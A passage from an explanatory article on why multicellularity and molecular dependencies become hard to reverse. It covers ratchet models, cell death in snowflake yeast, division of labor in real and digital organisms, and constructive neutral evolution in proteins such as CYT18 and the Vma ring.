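For 100,000 divisions and a mutation rate of one in a thousand, the formula gives about a 95% chance of closing a gap of 0.1, but only about one in 400,000 for a gap of 0.5. Extra divisions therefore matter most when the gap is large. Libby and colleagues calculate that a low switching rate improves the odds by a factor of 2.4 for a gap of 0.5 and by a factor of 3 for a gap of 0.75, compared with the worst case, in which every division produces a switch. The formula understates the chance of closing the gap, because a ratchet mutation closes it at *c*/1.2, and several smaller mutations can close it together.

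The order of the ratchets should depend on the size of the gap. Type 1 mutations can easily close a small gap, but when the gap is large, each misplaced solitary cell reduces fitness more, so selection lowers the switching rate first.

### Programmed cell death in yeast clusters

The best-studied candidate for a type 1 trait is programmed cell death, or apoptosis, in which a cell destroys itself. The idea came from an experiment in which researchers repeatedly selected the yeast that sank fastest in test tubes. Clusters called snowflake yeast replaced single cells in all ten populations within 60 days, and the clusters soon evolved higher rates of cell death. This was surprising because a cell's death can split a cluster into smaller pieces, which sink more slowly.

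Libby, Ratcliff and colleagues (2014), in *Geometry Shapes Evolution of Early Multicellularity*, looked for a benefit of cell death in the shape of the clusters. Each cell is attached only to its mother and its daughters, so breaking any one link divides the cluster in two. The middle of a growing cluster also becomes crowded. If cells can have any number of attachments, the inner layers of the simulated cluster run out of space at the twelfth round of division. If cells can have at most three, those that reach the limit stop dividing until a neighbor dies and breaks a link. In simulations of 21 rounds with limited attachments, the highest death rate therefore left the most living cells. Low death rates were best only when clusters had to be close to the maximum possible size to survive. The model assumes plentiful nutrients, and frequent death would probably be less successful if food were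 scarce and dead cells were not replaced.

A tendency to die can spread because the cells that benefit usually carry the same genes as the cells that die. *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* explains that each piece that breaks off descends from a single cell, which keeps most clusters genetically uniform.

A solitary cell's death breaks no links and helps no crowded neighbors. The geometry paper argues that a cell with a high death rate would therefore compete badly, outside its cluster, against cells that had never formed groups. That is plausible, but a revertant first has to compete with the clusters it came from, which have the same high death rate. Cell death acts as a ratchet only if it harms single cells more than it harms clusters. If it harms both equally after selection for fast sinking ends, the advantage of leaving the cluster stays the same.

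The trait also has to remain with a cell that leaves the group. In 2015 Duran-Nebreda and Solé suggested that the extra deaths were a side effect of toxic waste in large clusters, in which case a cell that went back to living alone would escape the problem. Pentz, Taylor and Ratcliff (2015), in *Apoptosis in snowflake yeast*, tested this by giving snowflake yeast a working copy of *ACE2*, the gene whose loss had produced the clusters. The yeast became single-celled, but its cells still died at a similar rate. The high death rate was therefore an evolved trait that a cell would inherit even if it went back to living alone.

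Pentz and colleagues measured how often single cells died but not how well they competed, so the harm to solitary lineages remained unknown. It could be substantial. If 2% of the cells in a solitary lineage died in every generation, the lineage would have about 18% fewer living cells after ten generations than one with no deaths. The harm also depends on where the cells live. Ordinary yeast forms colonies when it grows on a surface, and *A Newly Identified Essential Complex, Dre2-Tah18, Controls Mitochondria Integrity and Cell Death* describes how an ammonia signal triggers death at a colony's center. When experimenters removed the dying cells, the edge of the colony grew less. Single-celled yeast can therefore benefit from the deaths of its neighbors, at least if it stays close to them.

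Ratcliff said in Georgia Tech's *Ratcheting the evolution of multicellularity* (2014) that experiments on ratcheting traits were under way. In NASA's *How Did Multicellular Life Evolve?* (2017), Libby said that experiments to calculate how much stability such traits provide were still "in the works". The 2016 paper by Libby and colleagues calls raised cell death only "presumably maladaptive" for single cells. It recommends pairwise competitions among clustered and single-celled strains, with and without the trait. For cell death, that would take four otherwise genetically identical strains. The trait would count as a type 1 ratchet if, in conditions that favor solitary life, it lowered the fitness of single cells and lowered it more than that of clusters.

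Later work found another use for cell death but did not measure this harm. *Evolution of altruistic cooperation among nascent multicellular organisms* (Gulli, Herron and Ratcliff, 2019) reports that snowflake clusters evolved to stick together in groups of thousands, held by clumps of protein outside the cells. Only strains with a death rate above 2% did this. A second group trait had come to depend on cell death, as in Wimsatt's networks, but the larger groups were easy to lose. They were evolutionarily unstable because cheats that contributed no protein could still use what others released.

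The original benefit of cell death may also shrink as clusters grow. *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* describes snowflake yeast that became 20,000 times larger than its ancestor over 400 to 600 rounds of growth and selection. Its clusters have entangled branches and break only when many bonds fail, so the death of one cell should no longer split them. If high death rates then stopped being useful in the group, selection would lower them, which would also remove any harm they do to revertants.

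### Testing the model's assumptions

The model begins with a penalty for grouping when conditions favor solitary life. Libby and colleagues based this on experiments in which yeast clusters had 10% lower fitness without selection for sinking, and *Pseudomonas* mats had 20% lower fitness where cells did not need to colonize the surface. The penalty is not always present. In *Constraints on the G1/S transition pathway may favor selection of multicellularity*, Ducrocq, Laporte and Daignan-Fornier (2026) mixed equal numbers of ordinary yeast and yeast without *ACE2*, which forms clusters. Neither type outcompeted the other over more than 100 generations. The penalty, *c*, was therefore close to zero in that medium, and clusters could persist without a ratchet.

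Ducrocq and colleagues also found that clusters could outcompete single cells for a reason other than clustering. They removed *CLN3*, a gene that helps cells resume division after a period without food. In yeast lacking *CLN3*, cells that also lacked *ACE2*, and so formed clusters, resumed division sooner and took over the population. Clusters that the team made by deleting five other genes, leaving *ACE2* intact, had no such advantage. A revertant that regained *ACE2* would therefore do worse than the clusters. This would look like a type 1 ratchet, but it would result from another effect of the same gene, and no trait adapted to group life need have accumulated.

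The model's most important assumption is the size of the harm to revertants. The next table shows results for different values of that harm, with the model's other rules unchanged, including the benefit of *s*/5 to grouped cells under solitary conditions.

| Effect of the mutation on a revertant | Change in the solitary advantage | Average mutations to close a gap of 0.1 | Average mutations to close a gap of 0.5 |
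|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of *s* | −1.2*s* | 3 | 15 |
| Harm of *s*/2 | −0.7*s* | 5 | 25 |
| None | −0.2*s* | 18 | 88 |
| Benefit of *s*/2 | +0.3*s* | the gap widens | the gap widens |

The ratchet still works reasonably well if the harm is half as large as the benefit. It fails if most mutations that spread in groups also help single cells, as a mutation that improved sugar uptake might. Libby and colleagues suggest another possible source of traits that harm lone cells in the volvocine algae, a family of green algae that ranges from single cells to large spherical colonies. The best timing of growth and number of successive cell divisions may differ between a colony and a single cell. If so, adapting these traits to colonies would make the cells worse at living alone.

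The model also leaves out harmful mutations, so its ratchet may be too strong or too weak. Some harmful mutations would slow the group's adaptation. Others would harm a cell only if it lived alone. Selection could not remove this second kind while the cells stayed together, so they could accumulate and strengthen the ratchet.

The harm to revertants is not permanent either. Under solitary conditions, a revertant gets the full benefit of a new mutation, while a grouped cell gets only a fifth of it. A revertant that had lost fitness through three average ratchet mutations could regain it through three average new ones. But it would first have to survive long enough to acquire them, which is difficult if the clusters are already fitter.

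Because the model treats grouped cells as individuals with a different fitness, it cannot show whether a trait that helps the group but harms the individual cell would spread. Conlin addresses this by comparing three life cycles. In the first, separate cells gather into a group and later disperse. In the second, a group grows from one cell and releases single cells. In the third, groups split into smaller groups with no single-celled stage, as in snowflake yeast.

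Mutations that helped groups but slowed the reproduction of the cells carrying them spread fastest in the third cycle. In the second cycle they spread only if the benefit to the group exceeded the harm to the cell, and in the first they did not spread at all. Conlin concludes that ratcheting mutations are far more likely to become established in lineages that grow from their own cells and have no lasting single-celled stage. A trait like cell death could therefore become a ratchet in snowflake yeast, but would be unlikely to in yeast whose cells gather into clumps.

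### Life cycles that need both forms

The slime mold *Dictyostelium* forms groups from separate cells, so Conlin's result suggests that it would rarely acquire mutations that help cells in groups and harm cells alone. A ratchet would also harm it more directly, because it needs its solitary amoebae.

Suppose a mutation makes the slug better at reaching new places but reduces the number of descendants that solitary amoebae leave by 1% in each generation. If the amoebae divide for ten generations between famines, the lineage has about 10% fewer cells when the next slug forms. The mutation can spread only if its benefit to the slug outweighs that loss. A lineage that always lived in clusters would not suffer this loss, so it could accumulate many such mutations. In *Dictyostelium*, selection acts in every cycle on the ability of cells to live alone.

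A type 2 ratchet that kept spores from producing amoebae would do even more damage. In the calculation for alternating conditions, frequent switching was likewise best when the two phases were equally important. *Dictyostelium* does better than the random switching in that model because its cells change form in response to starvation, when the change is useful.

Libby and colleagues leave open whether lineages with this kind of flexibility evolve differently from those that lose it. A lineage like *Dictyostelium* would have to stop depending on its solitary stage before it could start accumulating ratchet traits. It could do this by having its groups produce new groups directly, as snowflake yeast does when a cluster breaks apart.

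## Division of labor and the loss of the ability to live alone

The traits in the ratchet model belong to every cell in a group, but in many bodies cells do different jobs. Some reproduce, while others feed, protect or move the reproductive cells. This division of labor could make a group hard to undo in two ways. A specialized cell may lack something that solitary life requires, and a descendant that goes back to doing everything itself may leave fewer offspring than the group it came from.

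### Survival against reproduction

The evolutionary biologist Richard Michod describes each cell by its viability, *v*, which measures how well it stays alive, and its fecundity, *b*, which measures how well it reproduces. A lone cell's fitness is *v* times *b*, so it leaves no descendants if either is zero.

Effort a cell spends on one task is often unavailable for another. Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Somatic Cells under the Dirty Work Hypothesis*, give an example from the volvocine algae. These algae swim with whip-like flagella, which are attached to structures called basal bodies. A dividing cell needs its basal bodies elsewhere, so it cannot keep its flagella connected to them.

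For a group, Michod multiplies the mean of *v* by the mean of *b*. Suppose half the cells put everything into survival, with *v* at 1 and *b* at 0, and the other half do the reverse. Both means are 0.5, so their product is 0.25. Whether that is an improvement depends on how well a generalist, a cell that does both jobs, performs.

| | Steep trade-off | Mild trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| A generalist's *v* and *b* | 0.3 each | 0.7 each |
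| Generalist, alone or among other generalists | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Group with half of each specialist | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Either specialist alone | 0 | 0 |

Under the steep trade-off, specialization nearly triples the group's score while each specialist's own score falls to 0. Michod describes this change as a transfer of fitness from the cells to the group. Under the mild trade-off, specialization cuts the group's score by about half. The two strategies give the group the same score when a generalist reaches 0.5 in each task.

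A trade-off is steep when returns accelerate, meaning the second half of a cell's effort on a task achieves more than the first. If the return on a task equals the share of effort raised to a power *α*, the generalist's 0.3 corresponds to an *α* of about 1.74 and its 0.7 to about 0.51. The break-even value of *α* is 1. Michod expects accelerating returns in large groups because reproduction there takes some effort just to get started, so a cell that puts in only a little gets almost nothing back.

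Before specialization, a lone generalist under the steep trade-off scores 0.09, and so does a group of generalists, so a member loses nothing by leaving. After specialization, a revertant that resumes both tasks still scores 0.09, but it gives up the 0.25 scored by the group it left. It is no worse off than its solitary ancestors were, whereas in a type 1 ratchet the revertant's own fitness falls.

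The group's advantage lasts only as long as the trade-off stays steep. If conditions changed so that a generalist could reach 0.7 in each task, a revertant would score 0.49 and outcompete the specialized group.

### Specialists need a way to share

Multiplying the two means assumes that the survival specialists' work benefits the cells that reproduce. If nothing passes between cells, each cell has only its own *v* and *b*, so every specialist scores 0 and so does the group, however many cells it contains. The gain in the table therefore comes from sharing, and sticking together helps only if it makes sharing possible. *Division of labour and the evolution of multicellularity* (2011) makes the same point with a model of two-cell groups, in which the extra fitness comes from interaction between the cells, not directly from their attachment.

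*Topological constraints in early multicellularity favor reproductive division of labor* (Yanni et al., 2020) replaces the means with a network that specifies which cells share with which. Each cell divides its effort between viability and fecundity, and the return on each is the effort raised to the power *α*. Cells can pass viability to the cells they are linked to, but not fecundity, because a cell must roughly double in length before it divides, and two cells cannot each grow halfway and combine the results. A cell's output is its viability after sharing times its own fecundity, and the group's fitness is the sum of these outputs.

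A group of four cells shows why the pattern of links matters. Suppose two cells specialize in survival and two in reproduction, and each survival specialist divides its product equally among itself and its neighbors. If all four cells are linked, each reproductive cell receives a quarter of a unit from each survival specialist, for a total of half a unit. The group's fitness is then 1, the same as that of four generalists with *α* at 1, so specialization gives no advantage.

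If the four cells instead form a ring with the two types alternating, each survival specialist has only two neighbors, both reproductive, and gives each a third of a unit. Each reproductive cell then receives two thirds, and the group's fitness rises to 1.33. The survival specialists produce the same total in both groups, but cells that never reproduce keep half of it in the fully linked group and only a third in the ring.

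This saving can outweigh diminishing returns. With *α* at 0.9, Yanni and colleagues calculate a fitness of 1.15 for the ring of generalists and 1.33 for the specialists, a gain of 16%. By the same formulas, alternating specialists beat generalists in a ring whenever *α* exceeds about 0.79. In terms of the earlier table, a generalist in the ring must reach about 0.58 in each task, instead of 0.5, to match the specialists. The generalist with 0.7 in each task still does better than the specialists.

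For large networks, Yanni and colleagues derive a rule of thumb. Let each cell have *z* neighbors, let half the cells be reproductive, and let *f* be the fraction of a reproductive cell's neighbors that specialize in survival. When *α* is 1 and cells share equally, specialization pays if

*f* > (*z* + 1) / (2*z*).

With three neighbors per cell, *f* must exceed two thirds, and with four it must exceed five eighths. Placing the specialists at random gives an *f* of about one half, which is never enough. Having few links helps because each reproductive cell is then easier to surround with cells of the other type.

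Many simple organisms have few links between their cells. Fossil red algae 1.2 billion years old grew as single lines of cells, and snowflake yeast grows as a branching tree. In simulations by Yanni and colleagues, specialization was favored in both shapes under diminishing returns. It also evolved when the simulated cells began without sharing and had to evolve sharing too.

Whether this applies to a particular organism depends on what its cells share. The model assumes that products pass only between attached cells, but the simple sugars that yeast releases from sucrose spread through the liquid. For that product, a yeast cluster is more like the fully linked group. The cells in the model are also genetically identical, so the model has no cheats that take viability without helping to produce it.

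Isolation is fatal to both kinds of specialist in this model. A survival specialist cannot reproduce, and a reproductive specialist depends on others to stay alive. If sharing stops, the whole group scores 0 even though all its cells remain attached.

### When changing tasks is costly

The models above fix the two tasks in advance. Experiments with evolving computer programs leave more room for strategies that nobody specified. In the software platform Avida, an organism is a short program that copies itself. Copying errors act as mutations, and programs compete for space. Programs can gain resources by performing logic tasks, such as NOT, which turns every 0 in a binary number into 1 and every 1 into 0. Most tasks take several instructions, so a lineage usually needs several mutations before it can perform a new one.

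In *Task-switching costs promote the evolution of division of labor and shifts in individuality*, Goldsby, Dornhaus and colleagues (2012) used such programs to test the economist Adam Smith's argument that a workshop gains if each worker keeps to one task, because workers lose time switching between tasks. They penalized switching, and as they raised the penalty in steps, groups increasingly evolved division of labor.

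A group whose members all specialize in the same task has not divided its labor, so counting specialists is not enough to detect division of labor. In her dissertation, *The Evolution of Division of Labor in Digital Organisms*, Goldsby (2011) used mutual information, which is how much an observer can learn about the task from knowing which member is doing it. It is low if every member does the same task or if every member does all of them. If four members each do a different task and all work equally often, it is 2 bits, enough to identify one task out of four.

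The experimenters also examined members in isolation. When switching costs were high, members often became unable to perform tasks without other group members around them, according to the summary that Goldsby, Dornhaus and colleagues (2013) published with their data. The groups had evolved to communicate, arrange roles in space and split single tasks into parts. That probably explains the failures, because a program that needs a neighbor's message or half-finished result lacks that input when the neighbor is gone.

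This is a loss of the ability to live alone, but a narrower one than being unable to reproduce. A program that performs no task may still contain working instructions for copying itself. It gets no resources, which would hurt it badly if reproduction depends on them, but it might recover if an experimenter supplied the resources or imitated the missing messages. The lone yeast cell that needs glucose is in a similar position.

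### Work that damages the genome

A second series of experiments concerned the difference between germ and soma. Germ cells can found the next generation, while somatic cells do other work and leave no offspring, like most workers in an insect colony. Michod and Bendich had proposed that this split protects DNA. A cell's energy-producing structures also produce reactive forms of oxygen, which can damage genetic material. With the split, some cells can do the "dirty work" of producing energy while others stay relatively inactive and keep an undamaged copy of the genome.

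Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues tested this hypothesis in a world of 400 digital bodies, each with room for up to 25 cells. Cells earned resources for their body by performing nine logic functions. The NOT function was harmless, but in most treatments, each time a cell performed one of the other eight, every instruction in its own program faced the same small chance of mutation. Once a body had gathered enough resources, the software picked one eligible cell at random to found a new body, which replaced an existing one. Every cell was eligible at first, but a cell could run an instruction that made it and all its descendants in that body ineligible.

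The experimenters ran 30 replicate populations at each level of damage. With no damage, few cells became ineligible to found new bodies. The proportion was highest, at about 72%, when the chance of mutation was 0.00075 per instruction each time a cell performed a damaging function. The ineligible cells performed an average of 64.17 damaging functions each, compared with 0.59 for eligible cells, and did 99% of the damaging work. They met the experimenters' definition of soma, which required cells to be ineligible and to do a disproportionate share of that work.

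In a program of 100 instructions, 64 performances at this level cause nearly five mutations on average, and 0.59 performances cause about 0.04. At the highest level tested, 0.075, a single performance would change seven or eight instructions. Even a cell that did only work would soon lose the ability to do it, which may explain why soma became less common at the two highest levels.

An ineligible cell cannot found a body in the next generation, so how the trait began was a puzzle. Ineligibility had no immediate benefit in a body whose cells did no dangerous work, but dangerous work put the body's genome at risk even as it sped up reproduction. The evolutionary records of the populations showed an intermediate step. Bodies first divided the dangerous work unevenly among cells that were all still eligible. The cells that did little of it kept clean genomes, and the cells that did most of it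 sped up reproduction. The hard-working cells became ineligible only later, which ensured that none of them could be picked to found a body.

To test whether this step mattered, Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues changed the rules so that damage done by any eligible cell fell on whichever eligible cell had the least damage. Uneven work could then no longer keep some eligible cells undamaged. On average, only 6.4% of cells became ineligible, and the difference in workload between ineligible and eligible cells fell by nine tenths. The original result therefore depended on the damage staying with the cell that did the work.

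The cells in a body started with the same program, so they needed a cue for which role to take. The experimenters disabled the instructions for receiving messages or reading a cell's position, then measured how quickly the body gathered resources. Disabling messages slowed gathering in 29 of the 30 populations, and disabling position information slowed it in 12. Tests like this measure entrenchment in Wimsatt's sense, but they don't measure whether a cell can live alone.

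Soma also makes cheating possible. If a mutation removes the instruction that makes a working cell ineligible to found the next body, that cell gains a chance to do so. However, the new body starts with a damaged genome, and its own working cells can pass on further damage. Selection among the cells of one body favors the mutant, but selection among bodies acts against it. Starting each body from one cell and limiting the number of cell divisions both weaken the mutant's advantage.

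### Why a digital revertant does badly

A solitary program has to work and reproduce with the same genome because it has no other cell in which to keep a clean copy. At the damage level that produced the most soma, the chance that a 100-instruction program keeps its genome intact is about 93% after performing one dangerous function, about 47% after ten performances, and below 1% after 64. A solitary program may not need to work as hard as a somatic cell, but the more it works, the less likely it is to pass on an intact genome.

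Conlin, Goldsby and colleagues (2023), in the preprint *Division of labor promotes the entrenchment of multicellularity*, tested whether division of labor makes returning to single-celled life disadvantageous. They started from a similar conflict between doing productive work and keeping the genome accurate. Digital multicellular bodies often evolved separate germ and soma, and single-celled revertants tended to have lower fitness than the differentiated bodies they came from.

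The team's software, *AvidaMT*, allows both single-celled organisms and multicellular bodies. When a cell copies itself, the daughter can either leave and found a new organism or stay and enlarge the body, and separate instructions control the two outcomes. A single-celled organism uses only the instructions for leaving. A body forms when mutations activate the instructions for staying while those for leaving still work. Reversion requires that daughters stop staying but can still leave.

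A mutation that stops cells from staying together leaves the rest of the body's program in place. The revertant may still carry instructions that depend on signals from neighboring cells. It could not found a new organism if it also followed the instruction that makes somatic cells ineligible to do so. A successful revertant may therefore need further mutations after the one that separates the cells.

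A revertant could be less fit than the ancestral body for two reasons. The body may have improved while the revertant does about as well as the single cells from which the lineage began, as in the example with scores of 0.09 and 0.25. Or the revertant may do worse than those original cells because the genome has adapted to group life. Only the second is the harm to solitary life that Libby and colleagues assume in their type 1 ratchet. Comparing revertants with both the ancestral body and the original single cells would distinguish the two. To attribute the harm to division of labor rather than to a long period of group life, an experimenter also has to compare revertants from bodies that divide labor with revertants from bodies that do not.

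Even when revertants have low average fitness, a single revertant fitter than the body can start a takeover. In *The entrenchment of multicellularity*, a talk on the digital experiments and related work on snowflake yeast, Conlin reported changes in both the fitness effects and the supply of reversion mutations. These correspond roughly to type 1 and type 2 ratchets. Conlin added that the changes could happen over a relatively short time.

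Division of labor does not always favor staying together, because free-living cells of one species can also specialize and exchange products through their surroundings. The model in *Adaptive evolutionary trajectories in complexity* compares groups of specialized cells with specialized cells that live singly. As some traits evolve, such as the delay before a cell takes on its special role, the advantage within a population can shift from groups to single cells. A lineage could then lose its multicellular body while keeping its division of labor.

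### A helpless cell and a helpless lineage

A digital somatic cell cannot found a new body, but its lineage could still return to single-celled life. Every new body grows from one germ cell, whose program contains the instructions for somatic work even though the cell hardly uses them. A mutation that made the germ cell do this work itself and send its daughters away would produce a solitary generalist, which might be a poor competitor.

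Specialization can therefore leave a part unable to live alone even though its descendants could still regain that ability. In Michod's example, each specialist alone scores 0, while a descendant that becomes a generalist again scores 0.09. An experimenter who isolates specialists measures only their score of 0. To find out whether reversion is possible, the experimenter must also search for mutations, or changes in gene activity, that let one cell perform every essential role again.

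The difference depends partly on where the roles are encoded. Goldsby's dissertation includes experiments that selected directly for division of labor. In one set, each group grew from a single individual. Some of these groups filled nearly all 25 roles, so one program could contain instructions for almost all of them. Each member's position helped determine its role. When given nine logic tasks, groups performed four on average and six at best, and they relied on messages rather than position. Each member of such a group carries the instructions for the other jobs, even though it may do only one.

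In another set, groups contained members with different genomes. When a group succeeded, the software copied all its members together into a new location. One such group contained 15 different genomes, which fell into two distinct families. If no single genome in a group encodes every role, the descendants of a member that leaves would have to evolve the missing roles anew or find another partner that supplied them.

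*Evolution of genome fragility enables microbial division of labor* describes an intermediate case, in which simulated bacteria make antibiotics. After 40 growth cycles, 61% of the bacteria produced 99% of the antibiotics, but after 400 cycles only 14% did. These specialized producers had lost many of the genes that promote growth, so they seldom or never replicated and could not found a lasting lineage. Bacteria that had kept those genes generated new producers in every cycle. Studying only the producers would give the false impression that the whole population had lost the ability to grow.

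Cells also vary in how reversible their specialization is. *Evolution of irreversible somatic differentiation* distinguishes somatic cells that can still divide, but produce only more somatic cells, from terminally differentiated cells, which no longer divide. In many plants and some cnidarians, cells can switch from other functions to reproduction. A somatic cell in such an organism may therefore be unable to live alone when isolated, yet have descendants that can.

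A lineage could still lose the ability to rebuild a generalist cell if its bodies persisted long enough. Selection maintains each role as long as some cell in the body performs it and the body benefits. But because no cell performs all the roles, selection does not keep them compatible within one cell. A somatic program might come to depend on signals from the germ cells, or use so much of a cell's machinery that the cell cannot divide. The genome would then contain everything a solitary cell once needed, but it would need several changes before one cell could use it all.

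### What digital organisms can show about living ones

In digital experiments, researchers can repeat the same history 30 times with one rule changed and inspect the ancestors in a line of descent one by one, which is rarely possible with fossils or living bodies. Comparing treatments in the study of dirty work showed that damaging work caused soma to evolve within that system, and the records of ancestors revealed the intermediate step that came first.

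The experiments are less informative about how likely these events are in nature, because the designers built in several of the conditions for them. In the dirty-work study, one ready-made instruction stopped a cell from founding new bodies, and resources earned by any cell automatically counted toward its body's reproduction. Living cells need physical mechanisms for both. The automatic pooling is especially important because Yanni and colleagues found that the benefit of specialization depends on which cells receive the product. The experimenters also imposed the conflict the digital bodies faced between doing work and keeping their genome accurate.

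*Exploring Evolved Multicellular Life Histories in a Open-Ended Digital Evolution System* (2021) acknowledges that digital programs of this kind can evolve advanced behavior but have no direct mechanistic analogy to biological cells. A mutation rate of 0.00075 per instruction, for example, has no equivalent in algae. Predictions about the direction of an effect can still carry over. If metabolic work damages the genome, moderate damage should favor a split between less active germ cells and more active somatic cells, and a descendant that loses the split should suffer more where the damage is greater.

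Experiments on engineered organisms can test parts of the argument. Wahl and Murray (2016), in *Multicellularity makes somatic differentiation evolutionarily stable*, built yeast strains with somatic cells to find out why single-celled species lack them. Either soma is never a net benefit in a single-celled population, or it is beneficial but leaves the population open to takeover by common mutants. They compared single-celled and multicellular strains directly and concluded that living in groups makes soma evolutionarily stable. Conlin and colleagues argue for the reverse effect, that division of labor helps preserve group living. To test that in yeast, an experimenter could make the multicellular, soma-producing strain single-celled again and compete the revertants against their multicellular parent, then repeat the comparison with a multicellular strain that has no soma.

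## Losing a function because a partner supplies it

The ratchet model of Libby and colleagues leaves out mutations that make no difference to a cell in a group but harm it when it lives alone. Such mutations are common when a partner already does the job of the mutated gene. A cell whose neighbors leak an amino acid, one of the building blocks of proteins, can lose its own gene for making that amino acid and grow as well as before. The loss doesn't benefit the group, but the cell's descendants may be unable to live outside it.

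Suppose a mutation lowers a solitary cell's fitness by *h* and leaves a grouped cell's fitness unchanged. Where conditions favor solitary life, the advantage of leaving the group shrinks from *c* to *c* − *h*. With *c* at 0.1, four mutations of the model's average size, about 0.029, would cancel that advantage, compared with three if the mutations also helped the group. The four would take much longer to accumulate because selection does not spread them.

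### How an accident becomes a need

Biologists have worked out this process in most detail for molecules inside cells. Stoltzfus (1999), in *On the possibility of constructive neutral evolution*, called it constructive because a function comes to need more parts, and neutral because the organism becomes no fitter. Gray, Lukeš and colleagues (2010), in *Irremediable complexity?*, described it as a ratchet. Lukeš, Archibald and colleagues (2011), in *How a Neutral Evolutionary Ratchet Can Build Cellular Complexity*, set out the steps:

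1. Molecule A does a job on its own. Molecule B has a different job, or none, but happens to bind to A and steadies its shape.
2. A mutation weakens A. Without B, A would now fail, but B holds it in shape and the cell works as well as before.
3. The mutation spreads through the population by genetic drift, the random change in how common a variant is.
4. A no longer works without B. A mutation that removes B now also stops A's job, so selection acts against it.

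In the fungus *Neurospora crassa*, for example, some mitochondrial genes contain introns, stretches that have to be cut out of the RNA copy before the cell can use it. Introns of this type originally cut themselves out, but in *Neurospora* some of them need help from a protein called CYT18, which mainly attaches an amino acid to the RNA that carries it. In most other fungi the same protein does not help with introns.

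Lukeš and colleagues object to other biologists' proposal that the introns became defective first and the protein then evolved to compensate. They argue that a fungus with defective introns would have been at a serious disadvantage, so the defects were unlikely to spread before the protein could mask them. Brunet and Doolittle (2018), in *The generality of Constructive Neutral Evolution*, cite later work by Lamech and colleagues that also suggests chance binding came first. Once an intron mutation had made the binding necessary, selection could improve it, so the history of one dependence can include both drift and adaptation.

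The order is clearer in trypanosomes, single-celled parasites whose mitochondrial genes lack many of the letters needed to encode their proteins. The cell inserts the missing letters into the RNA copy, using short guide RNAs as templates. Stoltzfus points out that a guide copied from a gene that had already lost a letter would lack that letter too. The guide must therefore be older than the error it corrects. In *Trypanosoma brucei*, more than 1,000 guides now direct 2,965 insertions and 318 deletions, and the process requires more than 70 proteins. Lukeš and colleagues doubt the benefits that biologists have proposed for this system. Some of those benefits might explain why it persists, but not how it began.

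### Why independence seldom returns

Suppose that independent lineages become dependent at a rate *u*, and dependent lineages regain independence at a rate *r*. If *d* is the share of lineages that are dependent, it stops changing when losses and regains balance:

*u*(1 − *d*) = *rd*, so *d* = *u*/(*u* + *r*).

If, for illustration, *u* were a hundred times *r*, the long-run dependent share would be 100/101, or 99%. If *u* were also one in a million per generation, half of a set of lineages that all started out independent would be dependent after about 700,000 generations. Individual lineages would still occasionally regain independence. *The Constructive Neutral Evolution of Behaviour* (2025), which extends the theory to animal behavior, likewise calls the ratchet probabilistic.

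A can remain dependent on B most of the time even if the rates don't differ much, as long as there are many ways to become dependent. Suppose A can come to need B at any of ten sites, and each site independently gains and loses that dependence at the same rate. Each site is dependent half of the time, but A can do without B only when none of the ten sites depends on B, which happens 1/1,024 of the time.

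Stoltzfus applied this reasoning to trypanosomes, using a range of values. If a guide covers 12 possible sites, and mutations delete a letter four times as often as they insert one, a gene with one edited site is 44 times as likely to gain a second as to lose the first. In the long run, four fifths of the sites need editing on average, and the chance that no site needs it is 0.2¹², about one in 244 million.

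Some relatives of *Trypanosoma brucei* nevertheless lost the need for some or all of this editing. *Hydrophobicity-Driven Increases in Editing in Mitochondrial mRNAs during the Evolution of Kinetoplastids* (2023) compares a mitochondrial protein whose RNA needs editing throughout in *T. brucei*, only at one end in *Leishmania tarentolae*, and not at all in *Angomonas deanei*. Stoltzfus's calculation changes one site at a time, which would make this loss almost impossible, but a cell that copied an edited RNA back into its DNA could repair many sites at once. The proteins still kept many of the water-repellent amino acids they had gained while editing was in place, probably because replacing them one at a time would destabilize the protein.

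Later mutations can also block reversal. Bridgham (2009) studied the glucocorticoid receptor, through which vertebrate cells respond to certain hormones. After the receptor switched to its present hormone specificity, five further mutations destabilized parts of the protein that the older form needed. Reversing the mutations behind the switch now produces a nonfunctional protein unless those five are also reversed. The five mutations improved the new specificity, so this is not neutral evolution, but it shows how *r* can fall after the original change.

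### A proton pump that came to need another protein

Gene duplication often gives a cell a redundant copy of a gene. Suppose a cell needs 100 units of some activity and each of its two copies supplies 100. Mutations can reduce each copy to 60 without harming the cell, but the cell then needs both. In simulations that Stoltzfus describes, this happened to roughly 10 to 30% of redundant pairs within a few million generations.

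Finnigan, Hanson-Smith and colleagues (2012), in *Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine*, tested a related process in a pump that acidifies compartments of the cell by moving protons across membranes. The pump contains a rotating ring of proteins. In most eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus), the ring consists of copies of the protein Vma3 and a single copy of Vma16. Fungi also need one copy of a third protein, Vma11, which arose at least 800 million years ago when the gene for an ancestor of Vma3 was duplicated.

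The team inferred the ancestral proteins from 139 present-day sequences, made the corresponding genes and put them into yeast that lacked parts of the ring. Such yeast cannot grow at high calcium levels, so growth there showed that an ancient protein could replace the missing one.

| Reconstructed protein | Yeast lacking Vma3 | Yeast lacking Vma11 |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor before the duplication | grows | grows |
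| Early Vma3 | grows | does not grow |
| Early Vma11 | does not grow | grows |

The ancestor partly restored growth in yeast that lacked both Vma3 and Vma11. To find out what its two descendants had lost, the team tethered each protein to one side or the other of Vma16. The ancestor worked on either side, but early Vma3 worked on only one and early Vma11 only on the other, so neither could complete the ring alone.

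The two lineages had acquired 25 and 31 amino acid changes, but very few were needed to reproduce the result. One change from the Vma11 lineage stopped the ancestor from working as Vma3. Another, from the Vma3 lineage, greatly reduced the ancestor's ability to work as Vma11. Ordinary damaging mutations are therefore enough to make a redundant protein necessary.

The experiment does not show that drift spread these mutations. The change that stopped the ancestor from working as Vma3 also made it better at working as Vma11, so selection could have favored it. Finnigan and colleagues found no evidence that Vma11 had gained a new function, though they allow that specialization may have raised fitness. In a commentary, *A ratchet for protein complexity*, Doolittle (2012) concedes that nobody can rule out a subtle advantage but calls neutrality the most justifiable default. That default assigns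 the burden of proof without adding evidence about what happened 800 million years ago.

Finnigan and colleagues did not know how general their finding was. *Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication* (2020) reports at least eight other duplications of the same ancestral gene, with similar changes in sequence. It also notes that the ring contains more proteins than the six the 2012 team described. The repeated pattern suggests that this kind of split happens easily, but similar sequences alone do not prove that both copies became necessary.

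### Proteins that cannot safely come apart

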